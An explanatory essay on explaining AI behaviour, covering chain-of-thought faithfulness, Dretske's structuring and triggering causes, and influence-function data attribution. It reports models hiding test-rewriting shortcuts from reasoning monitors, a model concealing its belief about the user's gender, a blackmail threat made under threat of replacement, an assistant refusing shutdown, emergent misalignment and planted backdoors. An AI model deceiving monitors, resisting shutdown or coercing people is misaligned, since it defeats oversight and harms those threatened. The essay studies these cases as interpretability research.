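Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning may not show why they answered as they did. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a language model that interviews job candidates and recommends whom to hire. It could give sensible reasons for each recommendation while relying on a candidate's race or gender. Reading the reasons wouldn't reveal this, but rerunning the interview with only the candidate's gender changed might.

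Written reasoning can still influence a model's answer, because the model takes it as input when producing each later token. The Anthropic study provides some evidence that models depend on it. Removing the most active lens directions reduced Sonnet 4.5's performance on mathematics problems much less when the model could write out its working than when it had to answer directly. The researchers think the written text was substituting for the internal workspace. If editing a written step changes the answer, that step helped to produce it, but an unchanged answer is ambiguous, because the model may have reached it some other way or repaired the step without saying so.

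A model's reasoning can also contradict what it tells the user. In Cooney and colleagues' experiments, the model that hid its belief about the user's gender wrote in its reasoning that it knew the user was female and should deny it. Cooney and colleagues didn't take this at face value, because they had trained the model on examples of such reasoning, which it might only have been imitating. The feminine endings in its French were better evidence, because they showed the model using the same belief in a task where it wasn't asked about the user's gender.

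Omissions from the reasoning are harder to interpret. Suppose developers penalised a model whenever its written reasoning mentioned taking a shortcut, such as rewriting a test that its code had failed. The model could avoid the penalty by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. It would mention shortcuts less often in either case, so the drop wouldn't show that it was taking fewer. This is a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

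If a model mentions fewer of its shortcuts, someone who monitors its reasoning can be misled into thinking it takes fewer. In an invented example, a model takes a shortcut in 20 of 100 runs and mentions it in 18 of those 20. Of the 82 transcripts that mention no shortcut, 2 are misleading. If training then teaches the model to mention only 8 of its 20 shortcuts, 92 transcripts mention none, and 12 of those are misleading. The number of shortcuts the monitor sees falls from 18 to 8, although the model still takes 20.

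## Triggering causes and structuring causes

An agent's stated reasons may leave out what caused its action. A complete record of activity in the agent's network would include the missing causes, but it wouldn't explain how the network came to be arranged so that this activity leads to this action. The philosopher Fred Dretske built a theory of behaviour on the distinction between these two kinds of cause in his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, and used it to argue that the meaning of an internal state can help explain what a system does.

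### The thermostat and the cursor

Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates the theory with the thermostat in his house, which turns on the heater when the temperature falls below 68°F (20°C). The fall in temperature is the triggering cause of the heater coming on. The structuring cause is the work of the person who wired the thermostat to the heater. That work, not the fall in temperature, explains why the thermostat turns on the heater rather than the washing machine.

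People rarely ask why a device is wired the way it is unless the wiring is odd. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, imagine a friend whose thermostat opens the garage door on warm days. The friend could explain that heat bends a metal strip, which closes a circuit and starts the door's motor. A visitor would still want to know why anyone had connected a thermostat to a garage door. The reason might be to cool the house, to let the dog out, or to play a joke.

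In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, Dretske (2004) gives a computing example in which moving the mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement, and the computer's hardware and programming are the structuring causes. This is a slightly looser use of "structuring cause", because hardware and programming are the arrangement itself, not the events that produced it. With neural networks, it helps to distinguish the arrangement, which is the weights, from the structuring cause, which is the training that produced them.

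Dretske treats behaviour as a process in which an internal state C causes an output M. If an experimenter pushes a rat's paw down on a lever, the rat hasn't done anything, because the cause of the movement was outside the rat. When the rat does press the lever, asking why might mean asking what brought about C (the triggering cause) or what made C cause M and not some other output (the structuring cause). In the blackmail test, C might be the "desperate" pattern and M the text that the software treats as a request to send a threat. The replacement notice helped to trigger the process, and training structured it.

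### What is left for meaning to explain

Dretske wanted to solve an older problem about how beliefs can explain behaviour. Suppose he walks to the kitchen because he believes there is a beer in the fridge. Nerve impulses make his muscles contract, and a complete account of those impulses would seem to explain every step he takes, leaving nothing for his belief to explain. A neural network raises the same problem, since its arithmetic determines the probability of every output, whatever its activations mean.

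Meaning sometimes has no effect. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* quotes Dretske's example of a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass. Her words mean something, but the glass would have broken even if they had meant nothing. Dretske thought the meaning of beliefs must have an effect, because otherwise he couldn't see why beliefs would be worth having.

His solution was to give the two explanations different jobs. Nerve impulses explain why a movement happens now, while meaning explains why the system is wired so that this state produces this movement. Take a rat that gets food for pressing a lever, but only when a light is on:

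1. *C indicates F.* Some state of the rat's brain, C, occurs only when the light is on, which is the condition F. In Dretske's strict sense this means that P(F | C) = 1, given certain fixed background conditions.
2. *Learning recruits C to cause M.* At first C doesn't make the rat press the lever. Pressing earns food only when the light is on, so the reward strengthens the link from C to pressing, M, and not the links from states that indicate other things. Learning recruits C because C indicates F.
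3. *C acquires the function of indicating F.* From then on, C is supposed to occur only when the light is on. If something else sets it off, C misrepresents the light as being on.
4. *What C means helps to explain the behaviour.* C now means that the light is on, and this is part of the explanation of why C causes the rat to press the lever.

Dretske's theory also identifies a desire for food with the tendency to form such links when the result is food. A trained rat that isn't hungry will see the lever and leave it alone.

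A thermostat goes through similar steps, but only because an engineer knew that the curve of the metal strip indicates the temperature and wired up the strip for that reason. The curve's meaning depends on the engineer's beliefs and goals. Dretske was more interested in learning because it can connect C to M without anyone understanding what C indicates.

### The same steps in a small network

Imagine an email agent that uses a small network to mark messages as urgent. One internal unit has an activation of +1 if the message contains a deadline and −1 if it doesn't. Another does the same for greetings. The network multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results to get a score, which it turns into a probability p that the message is urgent:

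p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Both weights start at 0, so p is 0.5 for every message. The training data consists of four messages:

| Message | Deadline unit | Greeting unit | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hi Sam, I need the figures by 3 pm" | +1 | +1 | 1 (urgent) |
| "The contract must go out by 5 pm" | +1 | −1 | 1 (urgent) |
| "Hi Sam, lovely photos" | −1 | +1 | 0 (not urgent) |
| "Canteen menu attached" | −1 | −1 | 0 (not urgent) |

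Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly changes each weight in the direction that reduces the network's error. For this network the rule is:

change in weight = learning rate × average of [(correct answer − p) × activation]

With a learning rate of 1, the first round changes the weights as follows:

- deadline weight: (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.5
- greeting weight: (0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5) / 4 = 0

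After five rounds, the network gives a message with a deadline an 83% chance of being urgent, and the greeting weight is still 0. In Dretske's terms, training recruited the deadline unit to cause the "urgent" mark because the unit indicated deadlines. This gave the unit the function of indicating deadlines. When a new message arrives, it triggers the mark, and the unit's meaning helps to explain why the unit causes the mark.

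Training only strengthened an existing connection, whereas an electrician wiring a thermostat makes a new one. Lockery and Stich consider the same point about brains. The sea slug *Aplysia* withdraws its gill when something touches a fleshy spout called the siphon. Researchers paired the activity of one touch-sensitive neuron with a shock to the tail. This strengthened the gill's response to that neuron, but not to another that they hadn't paired with the shock. Lockery and Stich argue that strengthening an existing connection fits Dretske's account as well as new wiring would, because he needs to explain only why learning favoured one connection over the others.

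Other parts of the translation fit less well. The example started with a unit that already responded to deadlines, but in a real network, training also sets the weights that make a unit respond to them. Steps 1 and 2 then happen together, and there may be no deadline indicator to recruit when training begins.

Training also changes all the weights together and doesn't reward any single state. The change in the deadline weight depends on p, which depends on every unit that feeds the output. If another unit already made the output correct for these four messages, the difference between the correct answer and p would be close to zero, and the deadline weight would hardly change, even though the deadline unit would indicate deadlines just as well. So the fact that a unit indicates F is at most part of the reason training recruits it.

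The strict definition of indication is also a problem, because training would probably recruit even a unit that was right about deadlines nine times in ten. Shea notes that Peter Godfrey-Smith similarly objected that natural selection often uses correlations much weaker than indication.

Finally, the rat's pressing produced its food, while this network received the correct answers. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) argues that Dretske's criteria for agency treat these cases alike, because a system can learn to produce outputs selectively in either way. In reinforcement learning, rewards depend on what the system does. Butlin thinks that only systems trained this way are agents, because only this training is sensitive to what an output achieves. If Butlin is right, an email sorter could meet Dretske's criteria without acting for the sake of anything.

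### Reasons without a history

Ludwig imagines a person who has existed for only five minutes. We would explain what this person does by citing reasons. But learning hasn't recruited any of the person's internal states, so on Dretske's theory those explanations should fail, as they should for Swampman. Ludwig also thinks it implausible that people who ask for someone's reasons are asking about the distant past. When we ask why a colleague opened a window, we want to know whether she wanted fresh air, not how she learned about windows.

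A defender of Dretske can reply that the example assumes what it is meant to prove, because it takes for granted that someone without a history can have reasons. Ludwig answers that how easily we understand the example is itself evidence against the theory. It is some evidence, though defenders of teleological theories distrust intuitions about such cases, as they do with Swampman.

A different form of this objection applies to trained networks, even though they all have histories. In the blackmail test, the model learned about the officer's affair from an email, and its weights didn't change afterwards, so training can't have recruited a state because it indicated this particular affair. Dretske's theory would have to claim more generally that training recruited the machinery the model uses to take in and use such facts. That is plausible, but it explains the machinery and not the particular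 belief people cite to explain the threat.

*Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993) proposes a way to relax Dretske's requirement for machines. Engineers could load a machine with states that don't yet represent anything but are "destined" to become particular representations. Such a machine wouldn't have to acquire the states themselves from its environment.

### One belief, many actions

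Ludwig also objects that Dretske's theory does not account for the range of actions a single belief can cause. Someone who believes that a colleague has insulted him may do nothing if he is timid. If he is easily angered, he may return the insult, hit the colleague or start planning a public humiliation. What he does depends on his other beliefs and desires, and the list of possible actions is endless. Dretske's theory explains why C causes the output that learning recruited it to cause, but not why C might later cause a different output.

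One proposed repair is that learning recruits C for a more flexible role, in which C's effects depend on what other states are present. Ludwig doubts that reinforcement could give C such a role, because the role would have to depend on what C is about, which may be far away, and reinforcement responds only to stimuli that reach the animal.

Large networks make the repair more credible than it was in 1993. Pretraining reduces errors across a vast range of texts, so it can adjust one state's connections to many later computations. The joint weight changes that made step 2 hard to apply help here. For example, swapping "France" for "China" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed several different answers at once. This shows that training can give a state a flexible role, which answers only part of Ludwig's doubt. It doesn't show that the role arose because the state is about France rather than about text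 that mentions France.

*Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) describes a related complaint made by many critics. Dretske explained why a type of state causes a type of movement, but the critics wanted to know how meaning affects each individual movement. In the email network, the training history explains every "urgent" mark in the same way, so it can't explain why one appeared at 9.15 this morning. The paper argues that Dretske's own metaphysics can be extended to single cases.

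### A function that arrives too late

Ludwig's main objection is that C acquires its function too late for that function to explain how C came to cause M. On Dretske's theory, C acquires its function when learning recruits it to cause M, and by then C already causes M. In the email network, the unit had no function when the deadline weight first rose from 0 to 0.5. The weight rose because the unit's activations matched the correct answers.

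Ludwig also shows that the theory has the wrong logical form. For Dretske, "C represents F" means that C causes some output because C indicated F. If we put this definition into the claim that C causes M because C represents F, we get:

C causes M because (C causes some output because C indicated F)

Whatever explains why C causes M must also explain why C causes some output. So C would cause some output because something explains why it does, which is absurd. Dretske could avoid this by requiring only that C indicated F in the past. But then almost everything would be a representation, including tree rings, which indicate how well a tree grew each year.

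Dretske replied that meanings act as pointers to the real causes, much as the word "sunburn" does. A burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, so calling it sunburn identifies the cause, although being sunburn didn't cause the burn. Ludwig finds it mysterious that anyone would use the pointer when they could cite the real cause, which is what C indicated during learning. He adds that a pointer doesn't make reasons causally relevant to behaviour, which the theory was meant to do. He seems right about that, but a pointer can still be useful when nobody could list the causes it points to, as with a model trained on trillions of words.

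The division of labour also does not remove the competition between physical and psychological explanations. Ludwig points out that neurophysiology can provide structuring explanations as well as triggering ones. This is especially clear for a neural network, because a record of every weight update would explain its final weights without mentioning meaning.

Ludwig himself thinks two explanations can both be true if one depends on the other. For example, a desk's solidity explains why a computer doesn't sink through it, and so do the electrostatic forces at the desk's surface. These explanations don't compete, because the desk's microscopic structure accounts for both its solidity and the forces. He thinks reasons should be related to neurophysiology in a similar way, though he accepts that philosophers still have to work out how.

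### Meaning, information or coincidence

Hofmann and Schulte (2014), in *The structuring causes of behavior*, argue that the real structuring causes aren't facts about meaning. They first argue that Dretske has to distinguish meanings much more finely than seems reasonable. In one of his own examples, which Lockery and Stich discuss, birds learn to avoid monarch butterflies because monarchs usually taste foul, and they then also avoid viceroys, which look the same but taste fine. The birds learned only from the foul-tasting monarchs, so the theory seems to imply that a bird's internal state means "foul-tasting monarch" and not simply "monarch".

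Hofmann and Schulte then argue that even these narrow meanings aren't the structuring causes. A better candidate is the fact that C carries information about F, which is different from C's meaning F. But they reject this too, and conclude that the structuring causes are facts of "co-instantiation", i.e. that C and F actually occurred together.

The email network supports this conclusion. The rule for changing the deadline weight uses only the activations and correct answers for four messages. Suppose the unit responded to numerals, which happen to appear only in the two messages with deadlines. The weight would have risen by the same amount, even though the unit would carry no reliable information about deadlines in other messages.

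Dretske could answer that coincidences rarely last, so if C and F keep occurring together over billions of examples, a reliable connection between them explains why. This is reasonable for large and varied datasets, but a coincidence can also persist throughout a training set. In the photographs used to train one network, for example, the wolves usually stood in snow.

### Explaining success instead of movement

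Shea agrees with Dretske that content depends on how a system came to be configured. But in Shea's view, the special role of content is to explain why behaviour succeeds or fails, with success explained by correct representation and failure by misrepresentation.

Suppose the email network marks two new messages as urgent. One is from a client who needs a reply by 4 pm, and the other is a joke about a man who had to be home by 4 pm. The deadline unit is at +1 for both, and the same weights lead to the same mark, so the arithmetic can't explain why one mark was right and the other wrong. The explanation is that the unit represented the client's message correctly but misrepresented the joke.

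Someone might object that we can explain this difference without mentioning representation, because one message contained a deadline and the other didn't. Shea's answer relies on what he calls bridging. When someone fires a rifle, the finger moves the trigger, the trigger releases the firing pin, and the pin ignites the cartridge. Saying that the pin's movement represents that the finger has moved would only relabel a step in the mechanical account. By contrast, a monkey trained to choose the larger of two groups of objects can detect the objects by many patterns of sight or sound and reach for them with many different movements. Only the number of objects unites these cases, so an account that lists each stimulus and movement separately misses what they have in common.

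Shea compares this to watching a teenager's thumbs during a phone game. The movements look random to anyone who can't see the screen.

By this standard, whether the label "deadline" helps explain the email network's behaviour depends on how the unit responds to new wording. If it responds to "end of play Thursday" and "no later than the 14th" as well as "by 3 pm", the label captures something that a list of phrases would miss. If it responds only to the word "by" followed by a time, the label adds as little to the explanation as it does for the firing pin.

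A further question is whether content causes anything. Some philosophers argue that a peg's squareness explains why it won't fit a round hole, although other physical properties of the materials cause it not to fit. Shea allows that content may explain behaviour in this way without causing it, but he thinks it would be hasty to conclude that content has no causal effect. The same reasoning would attribute the causal effects of neurons to molecules alone, and those of molecules to fundamental physics alone.

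### Tinbergen's four questions

Biologists also distinguish several ways to explain behaviour. Nikolaas Tinbergen, one of the founders of the study of animal behaviour, identified four questions about it. Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019), in *Machine behaviour*, apply them to machines:

| Question | Animal example | Machine example |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism: what produces the behaviour now? | The activity of a bird's brain as it sings | How a poker program evaluates the possible continuations of a game |
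| Development: how did this individual acquire it? | A young bird learns its song | An engineer's choice of training data shapes an image classifier |
| Function: what does it achieve that makes it common? | A way of hunting helps an animal survive and breed | Rival firms copy a profitable trading strategy |
| Evolution: which earlier forms did it come from? | The human hand evolved from a fish's fin | Early choices in microprocessor design still influence computing |

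Triggering causes belong under the question of mechanism. The other three questions separate histories that Dretske's term "structuring cause" can group together. Training may explain how the email network came to mark deadlines as urgent, while its company may have kept this version because customers liked it. That choice would explain why the network is in use, but not how it acquired the behaviour.

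Rahwan and colleagues note that machines evolve differently from animals. Most animals inherit from two parents in a single event, whereas one software update can change millions of driverless cars at once. Machines also have designers with objectives. Their role complicates Dretske's contrast between the thermostat and the rat, because a trained network learns from data that people chose for a purpose.

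Potter and Mitchell (2025) write in *Beyond Mechanism* that neuroscientists have tended to concentrate on mechanism. Researchers can now control what an animal does by switching particular neurons on or off, but those neurons aren't the whole cause, because they have that effect only given how the rest of the brain is configured. Potter and Mitchell count the strengths of the connections between neurons as causes too, since changing them changes which inputs make a neuron fire. The same caution applies to steering experiments on language models. Adding the "desperate" pattern made blackmail more common, but that doesn't explain why the network is arranged so that the pattern leads to threats rather than pleading.

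### What survives for AI systems

None of these objections undermines the distinction between triggering and structuring causes. A proposed structuring cause is easier to test in a small network than in a rat or a person, because researchers can repeat the training. They could reset the email network to its initial weights and retrain it on messages in which deadlines and urgency are unrelated. If their correlation in the original messages was the structuring cause, the deadline weight should stay close to 0.

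Dretske's further claim that meaning itself is a structuring cause looks much less plausible. In the email network, the activations and correct answers that occurred together in training produced the wiring, and the unit's meaning at best summarises them. Shea's account gives meaning a more modest role, in which it need not have produced the wiring.

In the blackmail test, the structuring cause may also have had little to do with the agent's own situation. If Kutasov and colleagues are right that the model was continuing a dramatic story, it learned to associate an AI facing replacement with the AI making a threat because this helped it predict stories. But the triggering cause was an email about this agent's replacement.

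It is doubtful whether an explanation of this sort gives the model's reasons. Dretske compared a thermostat that turns on the furnace because the room is cold with a duke who stands up because the queen has entered. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* objects that "because" has two senses here. A Dutch speaker can use *doordat* for the thermostat and *aangezien* for the duke, but not the other way round. This shows that people distinguish reasons from other causes, though reasons could still be one kind of cause.

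Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, accepts that a robot's programming and surroundings are the structuring and triggering causes of its behaviour, but distinguishes the reasons why something acts from the reasons for which it acts. Oversleeping can explain why someone missed a lecture without being their reason for missing it. Likewise, pretraining on stories about threatening AIs may be a reason why the model wrote its threat, but it isn't a reason for which the model wrote it.

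## Tracing behaviour to training examples

The email network had only four training messages, so anyone could retrain it without one of them and see whether it still marked deadlines as urgent. We can also ask how a language model would behave if a particular example had been missing from its training data. Training data attribution means estimating how much particular examples contributed to a model's behaviour, and many of its methods start from this question.

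Retraining a model without a particular example would show how that example affected the model's behaviour, but each example needs its own run. Even for a tiny model that trains on a million examples in one minute, testing every example would take almost two years. The comparison is also noisy, because training on the same examples in a different order can produce a different model. Researchers have to keep the order fixed or average over several runs.

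### A formula in place of retraining

Influence functions use the finished model to estimate how a training example affected its behaviour. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017. The method calculates how the network's weights would shift if an example z counted very slightly more in training, rather than if it were removed.

1. Training looks for the weights θ that minimise J, the average loss over all N examples. At the minimum, the gradient of J (the list of its slopes, one for each weight) is zero.
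2. Now add ε × L(z) to J, where L(z) is the loss on z and ε is a tiny number. The minimum moves by some small amount Δ, to a point where the gradient of the new total is zero.
3. Moving by Δ changes the gradient of J from zero to about HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, a table that records how much each slope changes as each weight changes. So HΔ + ε∇L(z) ≈ 0, where ∇ means "gradient of", and therefore Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹∇L(z).
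4. Let f be some measure of the model's behaviour. It changes by about ∇f · Δ. Dividing by ε gives the effect per unit of extra importance:

influence of z on f = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z)

In the blackmail test, f could be the logarithm of the probability that the model writes a particular threat, given a particular inbox. The last part of the formula, ∇L(z), describes how the loss on z depends on each weight. H⁻¹ adjusts for the other examples, since the weights hardly move in a direction that sharply increases the loss on those examples. ∇f converts the shift in the weights into a change in behaviour.

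Each example starts with a share of 1/N in the average, so removing it corresponds to ε = −1/N.

### Removing 6 from 1, 2 and 6

Take a model with a single weight θ and three training examples, the numbers 1, 2 and 6. The loss on a number x is ½(θ − x)², and the best θ is the mean, 3. We want to predict what happens to θ itself if we remove the 6:

- f is θ, so ∇f = 1
- the slope of the average loss is θ − 3, which rises by 1 whenever θ rises by 1, so H = 1
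- the slope of the loss on 6 is 3 − 6 = −3
- the influence of 6 is −1 × 1 × (−3) = 3
- removal means ε = −1/3, so the predicted change is 3 × (−1/3) = −1

The formula predicts that θ will fall to 2. The mean of 1 and 2 is actually 1.5.

The prediction falls short because the formula uses a Hessian calculated with the 6 still in place. Each number contributes a third of the curvature that resists changes in θ, so without the 6 the Hessian is 2/3, and the same push moves θ by 1 ÷ (2/3) = 1.5. The formula is exact only for infinitely small changes, and removing a third of the data is a large change. With a thousand copies of each number, the formula predicts that removing a single 6 lowers the mean to 2.999, which is less than a millionth out. But if we remove all thousand 6s and add up their predicted effects, the predicted mean is again 2, while the true mean is 1.5. So the formula can be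 very accurate for one example but poor for a large group.

The Hessian of a neural network with a billion weights has 10^18 entries, far too many to calculate or invert exactly. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the network's layers as independent and describes each one with much smaller matrices. They also explain that the derivation assumes that training has reached a single best setting of the weights. Large networks usually have many equally good settings, and developers stop training early. In practice, the formula approximates how the finished model would change if z counted for more, with a penalty for moving its weights and its other outputs. This may leave out z's effects early in training, such as helping a circuit to form.

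### The plea not to be shut down

Grosse and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, were the first to apply influence functions to language models this large, with 810 million to 52 billion weights. They took text an AI assistant had written and searched at least ten million passages of pretraining text for those that had influenced it most.

In one case, a user asked the assistant to consent to being shut down. It refused and wrote that it would "prefer to continue existing and learning". For the smallest model, the most influential training passages shared little with this reply except words. One was about an Israeli government that had lost its majority and so had "no right to continue existing". For the largest model, the most influential passage was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, doesn't want the crew to leave. Another described a man dying of thirst in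 a desert, face to face with a snake.

Grosse and colleagues think that the assistant was imitating such material at an abstract level, not carrying out a sophisticated plan. This agrees with the later account of the blackmail test, according to which the model was continuing a dramatic story. But the influence of this material is weaker evidence against planning than it seems, because stories about survival would presumably also be influential if a model had learned from stories to pursue its own survival. The calculations also covered only pretraining, in models smaller than the assistant that gave the answer, so they concern how such an answer became available to a model, not why the finished assistant chose it.

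Influence was spread thinly across passages. A score of 1 means that adding one more copy of a passage would multiply the probability of the whole answer by e, about 2.7. Across eight answers plotted for the largest model, no passage scored above 1, and few scored above 0.1. For famous quotations, however, the top passages always contained the quotation itself.

They also found that influence was strangely sensitive to word order. They tested this with sentences about an invented country whose first president was Zorald Pfaff. A sentence strongly influenced the completion "Zorald Pfaff" if it mentioned the presidency before the name. If the name came first, the influence was much lower, and deleting the presidency from the sentence made no further difference. A model that learned only in this way could complete the sentence in one direction but not the other. But the test measured influence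 scores, and full training might still connect the two directions.

### Shared words

The passage about the Israeli government illustrates a general complaint about influence rankings. If they mostly pick out text that shares words with the output, a keyword search would do nearly as well with much less computation. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Akyürek and colleagues in which a standard keyword-search formula rivalled or beat influence-based methods at finding the training text behind a fact.

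Rankings by text similarity and by influence agree significantly, at least in small language models. Influence functions rank documents very similar to the output fairly consistently, but similarity measures rank highly influential documents less consistently. A researcher could therefore use similarity to shortlist documents with little computation, then calculate influence only for those. But the shortlist may miss influential text that looks nothing like the output, such as the story of the man in the desert.

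If a model's output is a quotation, the training example it learned the quotation from should contain the same words, so overlap in words is expected. Overlap becomes a problem when someone wants to explain a trait that the model could express in many different words.

### From one output to a trait

Kowal and colleagues therefore change what the formula measures. In place of the probability of one output, f becomes the strength of a concept in the model's activations:

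f = v · a

Here, a is the list of activations at one layer, and v is a direction that researchers have already linked to a trait, such as "evil" or sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The rest of the calculation is almost unchanged.

Kowal and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, with four sets of training examples: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to maths problems. Half of the examples in each set were harmless. Training on such narrow material can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For each set, they trained the model, ranked the examples, removed some and retrained. Another language model then scored how evil the retrained model's answers were, from 0 to 100.

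Removing the examples that Concept Influence ranked highest reduced the evil score more than removing those picked by ordinary influence functions. Training on only the top 10–20% of examples could produce a much higher evil score than training on all of them. With insecure code, the score rose from near 1 for the full set to about ten times that for the selected examples.

One case suggests why the two rankings differ. A user asked how to get revenge, and the model recommended a black-market weapon, with asides about identity checks and privacy. When Kowal and colleagues grouped the training examples by topic, ordinary influence functions ranked legal terms, tax relief and restaurant meals highly, whereas Concept Influence ranked oppression, conspiracy theories and crime highly.

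We still need to choose f well. If v responds to desperate situations rather than to desperation, as might be true of the "desperate" vector, Concept Influence will find the examples that taught the model about desperate situations, and we will mistake them for examples that taught it about desperation.

### Comparing activations instead of weights

The full calculation is slow, and some researchers think weights are the wrong thing to examine. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* that one example changes billions of weights by tiny amounts, so its effect is hard to distinguish from noise. They instead use a representation gradient, which describes how the activations would have to change to make a given response more probable. For each example, they join the activations at the last token of the prompt and the gradient at the first token of the response into one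 list of numbers. They then rank training examples by how closely their lists match the list for the bad output.

One method for tracing behaviour to training examples was tested by hiding a small number of harmful examples in a large set of ordinary ones and training Llama-2-7B on the mixture. Of the 100 examples the method ranked highest, 99.6% on average were harmful, compared with 5.6% for ordinary influence functions. It did equally well at finding a planted backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. These scores measure whether a method can find planted examples, which stand out from the rest, but natural training data may not divide so cleanly.

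Kowal and colleagues also derive faster methods from their formula. If we ignore the Hessian and the way the weights connect one input's activations to another's, the formula roughly measures how far a training example would push the activations along v. The simplest version, the vector filter, measures only how strongly v is present while the model reads the example. It took 57 seconds to score 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence.

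The vector filter sometimes failed completely on the maths mistakes. This makes sense, because a wrong answer to a sum doesn't look evil, even if training on many of them makes a model behave worse. The filter finds examples that resemble the trait, while the full formula is meant to estimate how training on each example would change the model.

The vector filter, which needs little compute, did well on real data, where resemblance may matter more. Kowal and colleagues trained an older Qwen model on human-written conversations, a few per cent of them toxic. When trained on all the conversations, the model scored 67 for following instructions and about 2.3 for evil. When trained on only the 5% that the filter rated safest, it still scored 67 for following instructions, and its evil score was 0.8.

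### Checking a probe by retraining

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, investigated an unintended fault in the open model OLMo 2 7B. The model refused certain harmful requests until its developers trained it on preferences. Each example in this stage contains a prompt, an accepted response and a rejected one, and training makes the accepted response more likely relative to the rejected one. Afterwards, the model would comply with these requests if they included an instruction about format. For example, it would write a message spreading false information about a competitor if the user asked for no more than 50 words.

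Xiao and Aranguri collected 150 such requests and averaged the difference in activations between the new, compliant responses and the old refusals to get a direction for the fault. They then calculated the difference in activations between the accepted and rejected responses in each of 378,000 training examples, and ranked the examples by how closely this difference matched this direction. The highest-ranked examples had prompts for explicit or insulting material, with an accepted response that complied and a rejected one that refused.

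Removing the 30,000 examples that the probe scored highest and then retraining reduced harmful responses by 63%. Two other methods, one using gradients and one using a language model as a judge, achieved a smaller reduction when the same number of examples was removed, but a larger one when only a few were. Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, compared with $320 and $500 for the other two methods.

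Swapping the accepted and rejected responses in the same examples reduced the fault by 78%. Swapping removes a bad influence but also trains the model to refuse, so we can't conclude that the examples caused 78% of the fault. Finding out what would have happened without the examples requires removing them.

Twenty language models had written the responses in the training set. The researchers achieved the largest reduction, 84%, with a coarser change, dropping every response from the worst four models.

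### Examples that build a circuit

The measure f can also describe a part of the network. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, traced the origins of induction heads, components that continue repeated patterns. If "Zorald Pfaff" appeared earlier in a text and the latest word is "Zorald", an induction head makes "Pfaff" more probable. The paper defined f as a measure of how well one head does this, and restricted the calculation to that head's weights.

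They then retrained small Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million weights, through the period in which the heads form. Skipping the most influential examples, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Skipping or duplicating the same number of random examples had no such effect. Many of the influential examples were highly repetitive text, including web data, mathematical typesetting code and apparent rubbish like "AczgAczgAczg". The repetition fits what the heads do, but few people would have picked those examples by reading them.

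The models' ability to use earlier text to predict later text rose and fell with the heads. Chen and colleagues take this as causal evidence that the heads support that ability, but they accept that they can't rule out hidden factors. For example, the same examples might have improved the heads and the ability separately.

The models with skipped or duplicated examples eventually reached similar scores. Heads kept developing even when the researchers skipped 95% of the examples in the period they studied. Chen and colleagues conclude that the formation of these heads is a "collective property" of the training data. The influential examples help to explain why a head formed early rather than late, but not why it formed at all, because it would have formed without them.

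### No better than random

The successes so far mostly involve planted examples, refusals or tiny models. Influence functions have done much worse elsewhere. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reported poor results in most of their tests. They blamed errors in approximating the Hessian and uncertainty over whether training had reached a minimum. More fundamentally, they argued that a change in a model's weights need not change its behaviour.

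Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested the formula's prediction that a behaviour will strengthen if the training examples that promote it are given more weight and weaken if they are given less. They studied how four open models decline to answer questions that have no answer. They selected the 2.5% of training examples with the most positive or most negative influence on this behaviour, doubled their weight or deleted them, and retrained the models with the examples in the same order. The effects were unstable and sometimes went in the wrong direction, and selecting examples by influence had no reliable advantage over choosing them at random.

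Next they kept the same prompts but rewrote the responses, so that each one either declined to answer or gave an answer. Now the selected examples had much larger and longer-lasting effects than random ones. They found a similar contrast when they looked at refusals of harmful requests. On one test of refusal, OLMo2-7B scored 0.841 with its original training data:

| Change to the training data | Examples chosen for helpful influence | Random examples |
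|---|---|---|
| Delete them | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Rewrite their responses to comply | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Deleting the supposedly helpful examples did slightly less damage than deleting random ones, but rewriting them did far more. So influence functions had found prompts where a different response would teach the model a lot, though Luo and colleagues caution that rewriting doesn't test the original formula. Finding such prompts may be enough for someone who wants to change a model. The deletions matter more for explaining behaviour that a model already has, and they give little reason to think that these examples produced it.

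Methods other than influence functions have this trouble too. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026), Rosser and Lee studied seven behaviours of a model they had trained from OLMo 3 on 25,000 examples. They used gradients, probes and a language model as judge to rank the examples by their association with each behaviour. One behaviour was telling users that their feelings are valid. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained wording like this, yet removing the 2,500 most associated with the behaviour didn't make it rarer. For behaviours other than refusal, removing the top-ranked examples generally worked no better than removing random ones.

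Their methods weren't simply broken. In a separate check, they mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless ones. Each method then removed 6,000 examples:

| Method | Share of removed examples that were risky advice | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Influence function (EK-FAC) | 70.8% | 12.2% |
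| Similarity of activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

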